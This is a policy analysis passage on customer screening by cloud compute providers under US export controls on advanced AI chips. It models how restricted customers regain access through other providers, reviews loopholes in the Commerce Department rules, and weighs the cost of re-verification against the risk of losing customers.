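Blocking a customer achieves little if it can rent the same chips elsewhere next week. How much it achieves depends on the type of customer. In a simple model, a disqualified customer keeps access for E months at each provider and needs S months to find the next one, so it has computing for a share E/(E + S) of the time. A hacker who keeps a server for two days and replaces it within an hour has one 98% of the time, whichever checks providers use. If a restricted company needs two months to find another large cluster, it would have computing 75% of the time with a yearly refresh at every provider, and 52% with triggers as well.

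If the second provider's sign-up check finds the Shenzhen parent and the company has to spend a year setting up a convincing front, the share falls from 52% to about 15%. Re-verification at one provider therefore achieves little if sign-up checks at other providers let in the customers it turns away.

Large users of chips move when rules change. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly into the top ten importers of the most advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China, according to the National Law Review. Some of those chips were probably diverted to China, and some must have served local demand, so the imports do not measure how much business moved. But the movement was big enough that the US government issued a rule to stop companies getting round the restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau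 of Industry and Security.

That rule blocks some workarounds. It has no minimum share of American content, as Morrison Foerster explain, so a foreign-made server containing a covered American chip remains subject to the control. A restricted company can still use chips outside the rule, split its orders or, on the National Law Review's reading, rent compute inside the United States.

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have been easier to avoid. It did not treat a US provider's foreign subsidiary as a US provider, so a customer might have avoided the checks by signing with the subsidiary instead, as long as the subsidiary was not reselling its parent's US capacity.

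Losing honest customers is a bigger risk for providers. A customer with 758 H100s pays about $33 million a year. Assuming the provider keeps 20% of that as profit, losing the customer costs it $6.6 million a year. Refreshing all 220 large customers costs $104,000, and that cost would double if the refresh raised the yearly chance of losing one such customer by just 1.6 percentage points. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could affect American providers' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign governments, though they expect limited effects on competition because the checks would apply to few providers and customers.

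They also think several countries would need to adopt such a scheme to keep AI work from moving to the one with the loosest rules. A shared questionnaire would help in the meantime. If the main providers asked large customers the same few questions about owners, subtenants and expected use, customers could reuse their answers, and an honest customer would save little paperwork by switching providers.
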